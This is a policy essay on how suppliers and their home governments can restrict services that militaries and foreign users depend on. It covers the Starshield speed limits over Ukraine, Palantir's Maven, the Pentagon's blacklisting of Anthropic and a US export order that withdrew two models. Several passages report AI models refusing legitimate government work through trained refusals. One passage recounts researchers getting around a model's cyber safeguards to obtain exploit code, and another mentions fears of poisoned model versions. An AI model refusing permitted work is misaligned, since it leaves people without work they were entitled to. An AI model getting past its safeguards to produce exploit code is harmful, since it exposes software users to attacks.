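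The choice of where to restrict a service also has political meaning. Washington already barred Ukraine from using Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky complained that a similar limit over occupied Ukrainian land amounts to "partially recognizing the temporarily occupied territories as not ours" (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*).

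The limit was still in place in early December. UNN's *"A Positive Step": Budanov Comments on Trump's Latest Statements* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, said terminals had been cutting out for a month when they crossed the line at more than 160 km/h, and that no partner had officially explained why. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that speed restrictions remained. The same day Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that he had checked Starlink the night before and that it worked as intended. Both accounts could be true, because a speed limit would not affect a stationary Starlink dish. Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine* points out that Rubio did not make clear which terminals or kinds of use he had checked. Rubio also described Starshield as a separate defence contract that was not yet final, although Ukrainian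 crews had been flying on the service all year.

### What the limit cost Ukraine

The speed limit hurt two kinds of drone. One was the mid-range strike drone, built for missions of 50 to 200 km. These drones had been attacking Russian supply lines all summer, sometimes more than 50 in a day. They fly at roughly twice the capped speed. Slowing from 320 km/h to 160 km/h increases the time a drone takes to cover 150 km from 28 minutes to 56, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down. A pilot, call sign Loza, told the Journal that it now often takes more drones to hit a target. In the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, two Ukrainian military sources described extremely high losses on some missions and said others were cancelled.

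Russia has begun to send jet-powered versions of its Shahed attack drone at Ukrainian cities, and an interceptor held to 160 km/h has little chance of catching one. Ukrainian sources say that interceptors need terminals that work at 450 km/h or more. Zelensky said that Russian drones were getting through to electrical substations because of the speed limit. Even after normal service returned over government-held land, he said, Ukraine could often intercept the jet-powered drones only after they had crossed the front.

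Little data supports these claims. Ukraine's air force said in September that it intercepted more than 90 percent of propeller-driven drones and about 60 percent of jet-powered ones, and in early October it gave a rate of about 80 percent. TechRadar cites all three figures but has none for the weeks under the limit. Comparing rates before and after the limit would also be difficult because Russia was sending far more jet-powered drones. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports the Ukrainian prime minister's estimate of up to 6,500 for November, twelve times the number in August. That increase would probably have led to more burned substations with or without Starshield.

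Road deliveries of fuel to Russian forces fell by 60 percent, according to Ukrainian sources. The drone campaign caused that drop before the limit, so the figure measures what Ukraine stood to lose but doesn't show how much it has lost since.

Commanders differed on how much harm the October changes did. Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps led a summer offensive that retook at least 277 square kilometres around Lyman, said that the changes affected military operations briefly and that civilians suffered more. According to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, is more worried about lasting disruption, which it thinks could keep Ukraine from repeating successes like that offensive.

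Ukraine has nothing ready to replace Starshield. Mobile phone networks cover only some areas, and the Russians can jam them more easily. Relaying a signal from drone to drone requires expensive equipment and delays the video. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, works even over Russia but needs specialists on hand during a mission, so crews are likely to save it for valuable targets. The EU does not expect its own satellite network until 2029. Even with another network available, many drones would have to go back to the factory for new equipment. In the withdrawal-leverage calculation, these obstacles make the switching time very long, which increases the concession that a threat could extract. One manufacturer has already adapted to the limit by giving its new strike drone a top speed of 140 km/h.

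### Who gave the order

Nobody has accepted responsibility for either limit, and most of the competing accounts concern the one in October. Reuters traced that order to the White House in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, published by The Straits Times. The Wall Street Journal named Musk in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. Britain's Telegraph had a third version, which the conservative American blog Hot Air quotes in *WSJ* (2026).

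| Who | Account of the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | The order came from inside the White House, and Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service | Two US officials and a Western official, all unnamed |
| Wall Street Journal | Musk ordered it | Unnamed officials and others, who disagree on whether he spoke to Trump first |
| The Telegraph | Musk proposed it and Trump agreed | Four unnamed sources for the proposal, one for Trump's agreement |
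| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limit on Starshield | His own post |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" | Remarks to reporters |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | The Pentagon issued no directive, and Starlink can make decisions about its terms of service | Public remarks |
| Rubio | Reports of a White House order are false, and Musk decides on Starlink's speed and access | Public remarks |

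The three press accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Musk may have raised the idea, someone in the White House may have approved it, and SpaceX's engineers may then have changed the setting. Reuters did not say who in the White House made the decision or who carried it out, so its report is consistent with Musk being involved. The Journal's report is consistent with White House involvement, since one of its sources said that Musk had talked to several senior officials, including Trump, before he acted. Whether he needed their permission remains in dispute. Reuters said in *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military*, published by The Straits Times, that it could not verify the Journal's story.

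Some of the denials cover less than they seem to. An unnamed senior official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether anyone else had. Rubio's remark that Musk decides was about Starlink, the commercial service, while the drones that lost their links were using Starshield. Zelensky said Rubio told him privately that the government has more control over Starshield than SpaceX does.

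The way the October limit ended is some evidence that Musk controlled the service in practice. The Journal later reported that Trump asked Musk to restore service after a backlash that included members of Congress. If the military had set the limit, Trump could have called the Pentagon instead.

### When each can name the other

Ukraine could not usefully complain to its supplier about the disruption, as a customer under an ordinary contract would, because SpaceX's position was that the government controls Starshield, while Hegseth's was that the company enforces its own terms. On 14 and 15 October Ukrainian officials telephoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and a senior Ukrainian official says they heard that it was a White House decision. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to the news aggregator h.ua's *White House ordered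 limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Six weeks later Zelensky still said that SpaceX was responsible for the technical side and that he did not know who had made the political decision, according to h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026).

The arrangement protects both parties from scrutiny. Senator Thom Tillis announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role, but if Musk acted alone, the Pentagon will have no order to produce, and if a White House aide passed on the request by telephone, there may be no record. The Journal also reports that during the uproar SpaceX representatives called the White House to ask that both say they had coordinated beforehand. If both later give an investigator the same story, they may have agreed on it during the uproar.

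It is less clear that anonymity helps with coercion, because a threat extracts a concession only if the victim knows what to concede. At the time, Washington was demanding that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries, and American officials had threatened to withhold intelligence about missile launches. But nobody publicly tied the speed limit to that demand, and the drones that attack refineries do not use Starshield, which does not work over Russia. Ukraine could only guess that the speed limit and the demand were connected.

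Anonymity reliably protects a supplier's reputation, although the protection was only partial here. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, wrote to Musk in October, "As your European customers, we are watching you." Public pressure also seems to have worked without establishing who was responsible, since full speed returned within ten days. The November limit has lasted longer. It applies to less territory, and SpaceX denies that it exists, which makes it harder to campaign against. On 12 November, 105 members of the House of Representatives called for full restoration, and three weeks later Sybiha was still asking for it.

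### Cut-offs with a known author

In other cases the public knew who had made the decision. On 7 March 2025 Ukrainian users lost access to an American government programme that supplies commercial satellite images. Maxar, which provided the images, said within the day that the US government had suspended the accounts, and added that its own contracts with other customers were unaffected (Kyiv Independent's *Maxar Technologies restricts Ukraine's access to satellite imagery* quotes the statement). The purpose was also fairly clear, because Washington had just stopped military aid and some intelligence sharing to push Zelensky into peace talks. As with Starshield, a company supplied the service and the government decided who could use it, but this time the company said so and the government did not contradict it.

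In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for parts of the story. Because Microsoft announced both the decision and the reason for it, anyone who objected knew who was responsible and which rule to dispute. The practical effect was probably small because the unit, unlike Ukraine's drone pilots, had an alternative. According to the Guardian, it had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August story.

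What happened at the International Criminal Court is less clear. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft disputes the broader claim that it cut off the whole court. It said that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. That statement does not make clear who closed the account. Either way, the legal pressure came from Washington, and Microsoft could not have removed it by changing its own policy.

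To guard against a supplier's own policy, a customer can negotiate clearer terms, a notice period and a right of appeal. None of these helps if the supplier's home government forbids the service, because the company must obey the government regardless of what it has promised the customer. Ukraine could not tell whether it was dealing with a company policy or a government ban.

### Palantir's assurance about Maven

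A week after the Starshield limit began, Palantir's Louis Mosley told Reuters that nobody could switch Maven off remotely. He called the news about Starlink "extremely concerning" and said of Palantir's software, "There are no kill switches," according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). He added that customers decide whether Palantir employees help run the software, and that those employees must be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

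SpaceX can limit Starshield at any moment because every message passes through its satellites. Palantir quite possibly has no such immediate control over the software it supplies to NATO, because it cannot send commands to NATO's own servers if they accept none from outside. Palantir or Washington could still withhold other things that NATO needs, but most of the effects would arrive more slowly.

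| What stops | Likely effect on a copy that the customer hosts | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The licence | It depends on whether the software checks for a valid licence, and on what the contract allows after expiry | At the expiry date |
| Updates | The software runs, but faults and security holes remain | Weeks to months |
| Company engineers | Routine work continues, while unusual failures take longer to fix | At the next serious failure |
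| An AI model on someone else's computers | Features that rely on the model fail, and the map still works | At once |
| Outside cloud computing | Whatever runs there stops, which matters little if the customer hosts everything | At once |
| Satellite images and other data from outside | The map works but goes out of date | Hours to days |

These are estimates from how such software generally works, but what the bottom row describes has already happened in Ukraine. When the United States suspended the satellite image accounts in March 2025, soldiers reported that battlefield software that relied on the images was no longer usable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* (2025). The software had lost one of its inputs without anyone tampering with it, so even a true assurance that it had no kill switch would not have helped.

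Mosley's assurance also does not cover what Washington could order Palantir to do in the United States. Washington could forbid the company to send updates or renew licences, and Palantir could comply without access to NATO's servers. A US export directive in June 2026 similarly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The claim still lacks independent support. NATO's security clearance for Maven does not provide it, because a system that is safe to connect can still depend on its maker. NATO could test the claim convincingly by disconnecting a copy from every outside network, setting the clock past the end of the licence, sending Palantir's staff away, and having officers run an exercise on it for several months. Engineers with no tie to the company could meanwhile check the source code for anything that expires or waits for a signal. Mosley says that many customers already run the software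 without Palantir's help, so some of the evidence may exist, and those customers could publish it.

Software that could run indefinitely without its supplier would still not satisfy every government. In April 2026, months before the Starshield dispute, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads Germany's military cyber command, ruled out buying Maven because he objected to giving a company's employees any access to national military data.

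## Supplier limits on what a government may do

A supplier can also keep providing a service but forbid certain uses of it, either by contract or by training the model to refuse. Claude, the language model that Palantir connected to Maven on the Pentagon's classified networks, had both kinds of limit. In early 2026 its developer, Anthropic, refused to give up two of the contractual limits, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

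Most of the public evidence about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side contested.

### Contract clauses and trained refusals

The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic had written for military work. This policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

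Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude. The government version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring software cannot block anything. If an agency had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all. Clauses like these depend mainly on the customer's own lawyers and officers not wanting to breach a contract.

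A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals do not depend on anyone's cooperation. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its contractors to fix the problem. Training is an imprecise way to set limits because a model reacts to how a request looks. It can refuse legitimate work or help with a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. A customer can test for refusals before deployment, but will find only those triggered by the prompts its testers think to try.

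### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The two prohibitions applied throughout, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

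The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

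Built In, a technology news site, traces the public dispute to reports that the Pentagon had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The capture is probably the operation that Michael later described in court without naming. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

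Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

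On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to grant the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that he could not "in good conscience" agree to the request.

### The removal order and Maven

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next day Michael, whose four-page memo gave the reasons for the designation, emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here."

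On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order covered every Pentagon system and contractors' work for the department. That includes Maven, so Palantir could not keep Claude in the military's version even if Palantir, rather than the Pentagon, bought it from Anthropic.

The effect on Maven should be limited, because only its language-model features need Claude. Palantir can connect another model, but that model will need testing. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before approving it, and presumably do something similar for rival models.

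The removal was slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* observed that Claude was still running across classified systems during the Iran war, while defence contractors were already switching to other models. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the ban, and the National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration was reportedly letting officials and contractors use Claude in the meantime. By 25 September the original deadline had passed, but the Associated Press (2026) still described the removal as something the Pentagon could continue. It is unclear how far the work on Maven itself had progressed by then.

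Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, says the Pentagon cancelled them. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and used this as evidence that the company had suffered little harm.

### Two statutes and two rulings

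Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that foreign components left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 comes from a broader supply-chain law of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. The National Law Review describes the appeals court's reasoning on section 4713 in detail.

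| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
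| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it arose from a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn about a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon also had to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but it listed none in its letters.

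The majority in the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, did not dispute that Anthropic had acted in good faith. They held that good faith makes no difference under section 4713, because "manipulate" can mean to arrange or control something. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling how it works, so on this reading the section can apply whatever the developer's reasons.

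Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" limit its meaning, since it ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Similarly, a ban on stabbing, shooting or otherwise touching a guard would not normally cover a handshake. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

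The majority's reasoning does not fit the original dispute well. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about two contractual prohibitions, which Anthropic could not build into a model already running on military systems. The majority relied on trained refusals, which it found had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas linked the refusals to the contract dispute by citing a future risk, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. A new model could in principle contain such limits, but the Pentagon tests new models and decides when to install them.

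The courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same record. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy for AI safety, which suggests that the refusal caused the break. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to such measures. The refusal and the public criticism are difficult to separate, because Amodei made both in the same statement. Michael's memo supports Lin's reading, since it lists Anthropic's increasingly "hostile" conduct in the press among the things raising the risk. Lin was also reviewing more measures than the D.C. Circuit, including the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. The government conceded that no law authorised the order to contractors.

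Either law is enough to exclude a supplier, so the Pentagon needed to win under only one of them. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein called the designation "a show of force that will not stick" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026). So far, their prediction has held under section 3252 but not under section 4713.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.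 Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The government's case

Neither ruling settles whether a supplier ought to set such limits in the first place. The government's argument, as Trump, Hegseth and their lawyers have made it, goes roughly like this:

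1. The president and the people he appoints command the armed forces. Nobody elected the executives of a technology company.
2. The law already limits what the military may do, and the Pentagon is asking only for lawful uses.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own policy in place of the law, which gives it a veto over military operations.
4. A model that refuses a task in combat could get soldiers killed. Nobody can fully inspect a model, so the military might discover a hidden limit only at that moment.
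5. The military must therefore be free to remove such a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' products.

The claim about elected authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's limits may be wise, but another company could use the same freedom to forbid uses that most voters want, such as helping to defend an ally. Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A general could reasonably see this as asking a company for permission.

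The claim about combat is weaker than it looks, at least for Claude. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, but it emerged in court that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government stopped relying on the memo's argument and turned to the danger of "poisoned" future versions, which is harder to rule out but applies to every AI developer. Ordinary trained refusals are a more realistic worry, because they require no bad faith and testing may miss them.

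Even if all of this is right, it is mainly a reason to stop buying the product. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the designation because a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses" makes operations uncertain, but it also accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Unlike an ordinary cancellation, the designation reaches models inside other companies' products. The D.C. Circuit thought this justified a "clean break", since going through the department's systems one by one would take time and money. A month earlier, the Pentagon had told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, and she answered that the existing rules appear to include ways to do so.

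### The company's case

Anthropic's argument combines engineering claims with political ones:

1. AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, and Congress did not write existing law with them in mind. A use can therefore be legal because no legislator ever considered it.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without a person, and a mistake could be grave. Anthropic bases this on its own training and testing of the model.
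3. A few uses of AI would damage democracy even if a democratic government carried them out.
4. A company may decline to sell its product for such uses, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records, read public posts and search its own files. In the past it needed an analyst for each person it wanted to follow closely, so it could follow only a few. A model that does the analyst's work could follow millions of people under the same rules. The shortage of analysts had protected people's privacy without the need for a statute. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the person using it intended.

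A military customer should find the reliability claim easiest to accept, because it is about what the product can do today. The claim is also temporary, because if a later model passed the tests, Anthropic would have to allow autonomous weapons or object on moral grounds instead. The Pentagon can also run its own tests, and it may decide that an unreliable weapon is still better than the alternative in some battles.

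Everyone in the litigation agrees that Anthropic may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon may stop buying. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the right to refuse does not give a company the right to decide how the military behaves once it has another supplier. It protects Anthropic from having to take part in something it thinks is wrong, a more modest aim than preventing it.

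### Leaving the decision to legislators

Perhaps legislators should decide, rather than the supplier or the defence secretary. If the military may do whatever is lawful, the limits on it depend on the law, which legislators can change. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. It would also answer both Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives and Amodei's complaint about outdated law.

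I think limits set by legislators, rather than by the supplier or the military, have the best claim to democratic authority. But they depend on legislators acting in time and knowing what the military does in secret. Officials also interpret the laws that bind them, often in documents the public never sees.

 A legislature can also vote to permit the very uses that a supplier refused.

Congress's wording has already shaped this dispute. Anthropic won under a provision that refers to an "adversary" and lost under one that refers to "any person". The D.C. Circuit's majority, however, left the balancing of risks to "the President and the Secretary of War". *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill in July contained language to stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. That would protect a supplier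 that refuses, but it would not limit what the military does with another supplier's model.

### When other suppliers say yes

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memo had already set the most important term by requiring "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

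OpenAI's contract permits every lawful use, but its safety layer may still make the model refuse a few. If it does, the arrangement is roughly the reverse of Anthropic's. Such refusals could expose a supplier to legal risk after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because the majority treated limits built into a product as manipulation. OpenAI is presumably protected as long as the Pentagon consents.

One company's refusal therefore does little to stop a government that has other suppliers. It can cause delay, and the 180-day order roughly indicates how much delay the Pentagon expected. It can also deprive the government of the best model, which matters more when the others are far behind. Suppliers can prevent a use altogether only if every capable one refuses.

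Supplier refusals can stop a government only if every supplier able to do the work refuses. If there are *n* such suppliers and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the government finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − *r*ⁿ. The refusal rate *r* is hypothetical.

| Capable suppliers | Chance of finding a willing one if each refuses 80% of the time | Chance if each refuses 50% of the time |
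|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% |

With four suppliers to ask, a government is more likely than not to find one that agrees, even if each usually refuses. Real companies, however, do not decide independently. When one publicly refuses, others might be encouraged to hold out, or they might see a chance to win a large customer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make a united refusal harder because a government can run one without the developer's help and retrain it to remove its refusals.

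### What blacklisting teaches the next supplier

Before February 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose the contract, which for Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. This is the company's own estimate, and court orders have so far kept it from being tested. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

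The threat of exclusion may matter less to the largest laboratories. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Judge Lin gave little weight to the company's growth in this period because her injunction was protecting the company. A smaller supplier that sells mostly to the government could not count on surviving long enough to win in court.

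Some of the pressure on suppliers comes from uncertainty. Lin rejected Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, but contractors must still keep its products out of their work on federal contracts that carry the exclusion. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, a payroll tool that uses Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. A company deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon must consider that its other customers may leave too.

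The D.C. Circuit's reading also lets the government act against suppliers for having the ordinary ability to withdraw their services. The National Law Review warns that a software company could count as a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer that does not pay, or because it can send updates. Most suppliers in Maven's supply chain can do at least one of these. The government would rarely want to designate them all, but it could choose which ones to designate, so a supplier that had annoyed it would have reason to worry. Washington Monthly's *The Pentagon's Orwellian Case Against Anthropic* (2026) makes a similar point about biomedical firms, which the executive could punish for their rules on disclosing research.

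There is little evidence yet of how other laboratories have responded. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. All of them supported Anthropic in the case, so they had reason to stress the harm. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggests that the export directive of June 2026 was further payback for the refusal, and a rival could easily draw the same conclusion whether or not it is true.

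Suppliers may also become less willing to ask questions. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations, even though the company took no further action. An engineer at another supplier who notices something troubling now has a reason to keep quiet, so the armed forces could lose warnings about software faults as well as objections to their policies.

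## A home government's hold over foreign users

A supplier's home government is the one with legal authority over it because the company is based on that government's territory. This government can cut off users abroad without having any authority over them, because the supplier has to obey its orders. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court because it is an American company with its own business to defend. Foreign customers had no comparable standing in June 2026, when the US government took away their access to two of Anthropic's models by writing to the company.

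### Orders that foreign users never receive

In June Washington used export licensing. American law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreigners. The requirement usually appears in public rules, but the department can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for particular transactions, and it doesn't have to tell the company's customers. Just Security, an American online law journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China.

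Sanctions are suited to a small number of targets, such as the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost his Microsoft email account because of them in 2025. A government would find it awkward to use sanctions to keep a product from all its allies at once, because it would have to name each ally publicly.

A home government can order a supplier to disclose a foreign user's data without interrupting the service. The US Treasury could demand SWIFT's records after 2001 because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. Since 2018, the CLOUD Act has required American cloud providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, and a court can forbid them to tell the customer. A foreign government's exposure therefore depends less on where its files are stored than on whether the supplier can access them.

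A government can also make an informal request instead of issuing an order. A company that needs the government's licences, contracts and goodwill may agree, and its customers then have no order to challenge.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

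Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), whose account is based on a copy Bloomberg News saw. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

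Because of that last condition, Americans lost access to the models as well. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa could still have logged in, and serving her would have broken the order. The order took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone the same day.

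Nobody has published a full count of who lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Businesses that used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task. According to defensebrief in the defence newsletter *Shifting the Narrative*, there was no exemption for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States more closely than any other countries.

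Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to test for vulnerabilities. This widely repeated figure shows how many institutions had an interest in this line of models, not how many lost a service, because Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

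The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account, which is that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order kept very little from an adversary. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the official who later defended the order to Congress cited the government's risk assessment without describing it.

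Service came back in stages:

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General users | Trusted Glasswing partners |
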